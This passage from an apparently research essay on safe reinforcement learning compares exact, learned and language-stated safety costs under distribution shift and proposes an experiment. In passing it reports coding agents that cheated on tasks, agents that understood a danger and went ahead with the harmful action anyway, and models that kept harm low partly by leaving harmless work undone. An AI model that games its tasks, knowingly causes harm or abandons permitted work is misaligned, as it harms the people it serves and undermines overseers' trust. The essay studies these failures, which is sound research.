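The low cost with reordered instructions may partly reflect inactivity, a problem that *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) also raises for these simulated tasks. When Zhang and colleagues made tasks nearly impossible, their agent often explored cautiously and then stopped. Its average cost was 2.20, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and averaged 71.68.

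These results don't show which of the three causes was responsible. In familiar conditions, 62% of the agent's remaining cost came from hitting objects it had seen earlier but could no longer see, which looks like a failure of memory, and so of competence. After the visual changes, the agent might have failed to recognize a recolored wall, or it might have learned to avoid only walls of familiar colors. The paper doesn't break down the costs in those conditions.

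In a further test, the agent incurred a cost of 0.53 for five kinds of unsafe event that weren't in its training, such as hitting walls and knocking things over, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. This is only weak evidence that the agent learned a general idea of safety, because the original cost function already covered at least 95% of these events.

### Whether vaguer targets should do worse

A pessimist could argue that if constraints fail even when the cost is specified exactly, alignment targets that developers infer from examples should fail more often. An inferred target is subject to all the same errors, plus errors in the examples and ratings.

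This argument holds only for violations with the right cause. The skidding car would crash however its designers specified the cost, and its failure should become less common as its predictions improve. An inferred cost can also be more cautious than the true one. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained agents from labels on stretches of behavior. A stretch counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. If $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often a state and action appear in safe and unsafe stretches, their method treats the pair as unsafe when

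$$\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}<\frac12.$$

A harmless doorway that appears in four safe stretches and six unsafe ones therefore counts as unsafe. An unsafe step never appears in a safe stretch, so with correct labels the method can overestimate cost but not underestimate it. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost. However, the proof requires feedback on every state and action, and new conditions can easily include states or actions that nobody has labeled.

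Most of these experiments use small networks without general knowledge, so their results may be too pessimistic about language models. An agent that has only ever touched red glass can't know that blue glass cuts, but a language model can, so it might obey a rule in situations where a small network would fail. The coding agents that stopped cheating after one sentence support this view, as does the restraint that carried over to new workflows in Shen's experiments.

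Many of the agents in *SEAM* evidently understood the danger and still went ahead. Stating a rule may help even less with robots. *SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies that take written instructions, and 23.9% of all attempts completed the task but broke a safety requirement. A general safety reminder helped only slightly, and a scene-specific warning made the overall results worse.

More capable or better-trained models may still close this gap. The five configurations of proprietary models in *SEAM*, including versions of Claude and GPT, took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of them had low rates partly because they left much of the harmless work undone, but GPT-6.1-sol at low effort completed 83.6% of that work.

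### An experiment with three kinds of cost

To connect the two fields, researchers could train agents on the same household tasks in three ways. One group would receive the exact cost at every step, another would learn the cost from labeled examples, and a third would get the rule in words. Each group would include both small networks and large pretrained models. The researchers would then freeze the agents and test them under three kinds of shift, each in several sizes:

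- Slippery floors would test whether the agents mispredict their own movements.
- Recolored hazards would test whether they learned a wrong stand-in.
- More profitable shortcuts would test how much harm they accept.

Experiments that vary how agents learn the cost would have to vary how they learn the task in the same way. If agents received exact rewards but had to infer the cost from labels, a larger loss of safety than of competence might come from the labels rather than from anything special about constraints. So some agents should also learn the goal from labels or from words. A stricter comparison would use the same objects for the goal and the constraint. Half of the agents would earn reward for touching blue crates, and the other half would incur a cost for it. If the crates then changed shape, researchers could compare how often the first group failed to seek them with how often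 the second failed to avoid them.

Task and safety should also start equally far from their thresholds, for example with 10% of episodes failing on each side. Severity needs a common scale too. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure how far the worst violation in an episode exceeds its threshold, relative to a fixed distance:

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{excess over the threshold}}{\text{severe level}-\text{threshold}}\Big).$$

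If the threshold for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. The same formula could measure how far a robot falls short of its goal. Success rates alone would not capture most of this. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated benchmarks, all fifteen policies with average success above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes.

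Existing studies cover parts of this design. Chirra and colleagues compared exact and learned costs and found similar average costs, 34.2 and 35.1, on a task with a limit of 40. They also used a cost function learned with one simulated robot to train a four-legged one. That robot's cost averaged 37.3, compared with 40.9 for one trained on the true cost, but it earned somewhat less reward. A learned cost can therefore carry over to a new body. But the second robot learned its policy from scratch, so the result doesn't show how a frozen policy would behave under shift. The labels also came from the true cost function, so they contained no human mistakes.

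Other work replaces the exact cost with human preferences, written rules or a model's judgment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the cost limit from preferences. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained a network to translate written rules into a map of forbidden states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses pretrained language models to infer costs from such rules. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, trained robots on safety scores from a vision-language model and report 57% less cost on average than *SafeVLA*, with a higher success rate. They also changed the training algorithm, so the improvement doesn't show that inferred costs are better than exact ones.

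If safety failed before the task by a similar margin in all three groups, experiments with explicit costs would be useful evidence about vaguer targets. If the margin was larger for learned costs, the pessimistic argument would gain support. If the margin disappeared in pretrained models that received the rule in words, results from small networks would be weak evidence about advanced AI. The experiment could still cover only harms that a simulator can score, because researchers need the true cost to check what the agents have learned.
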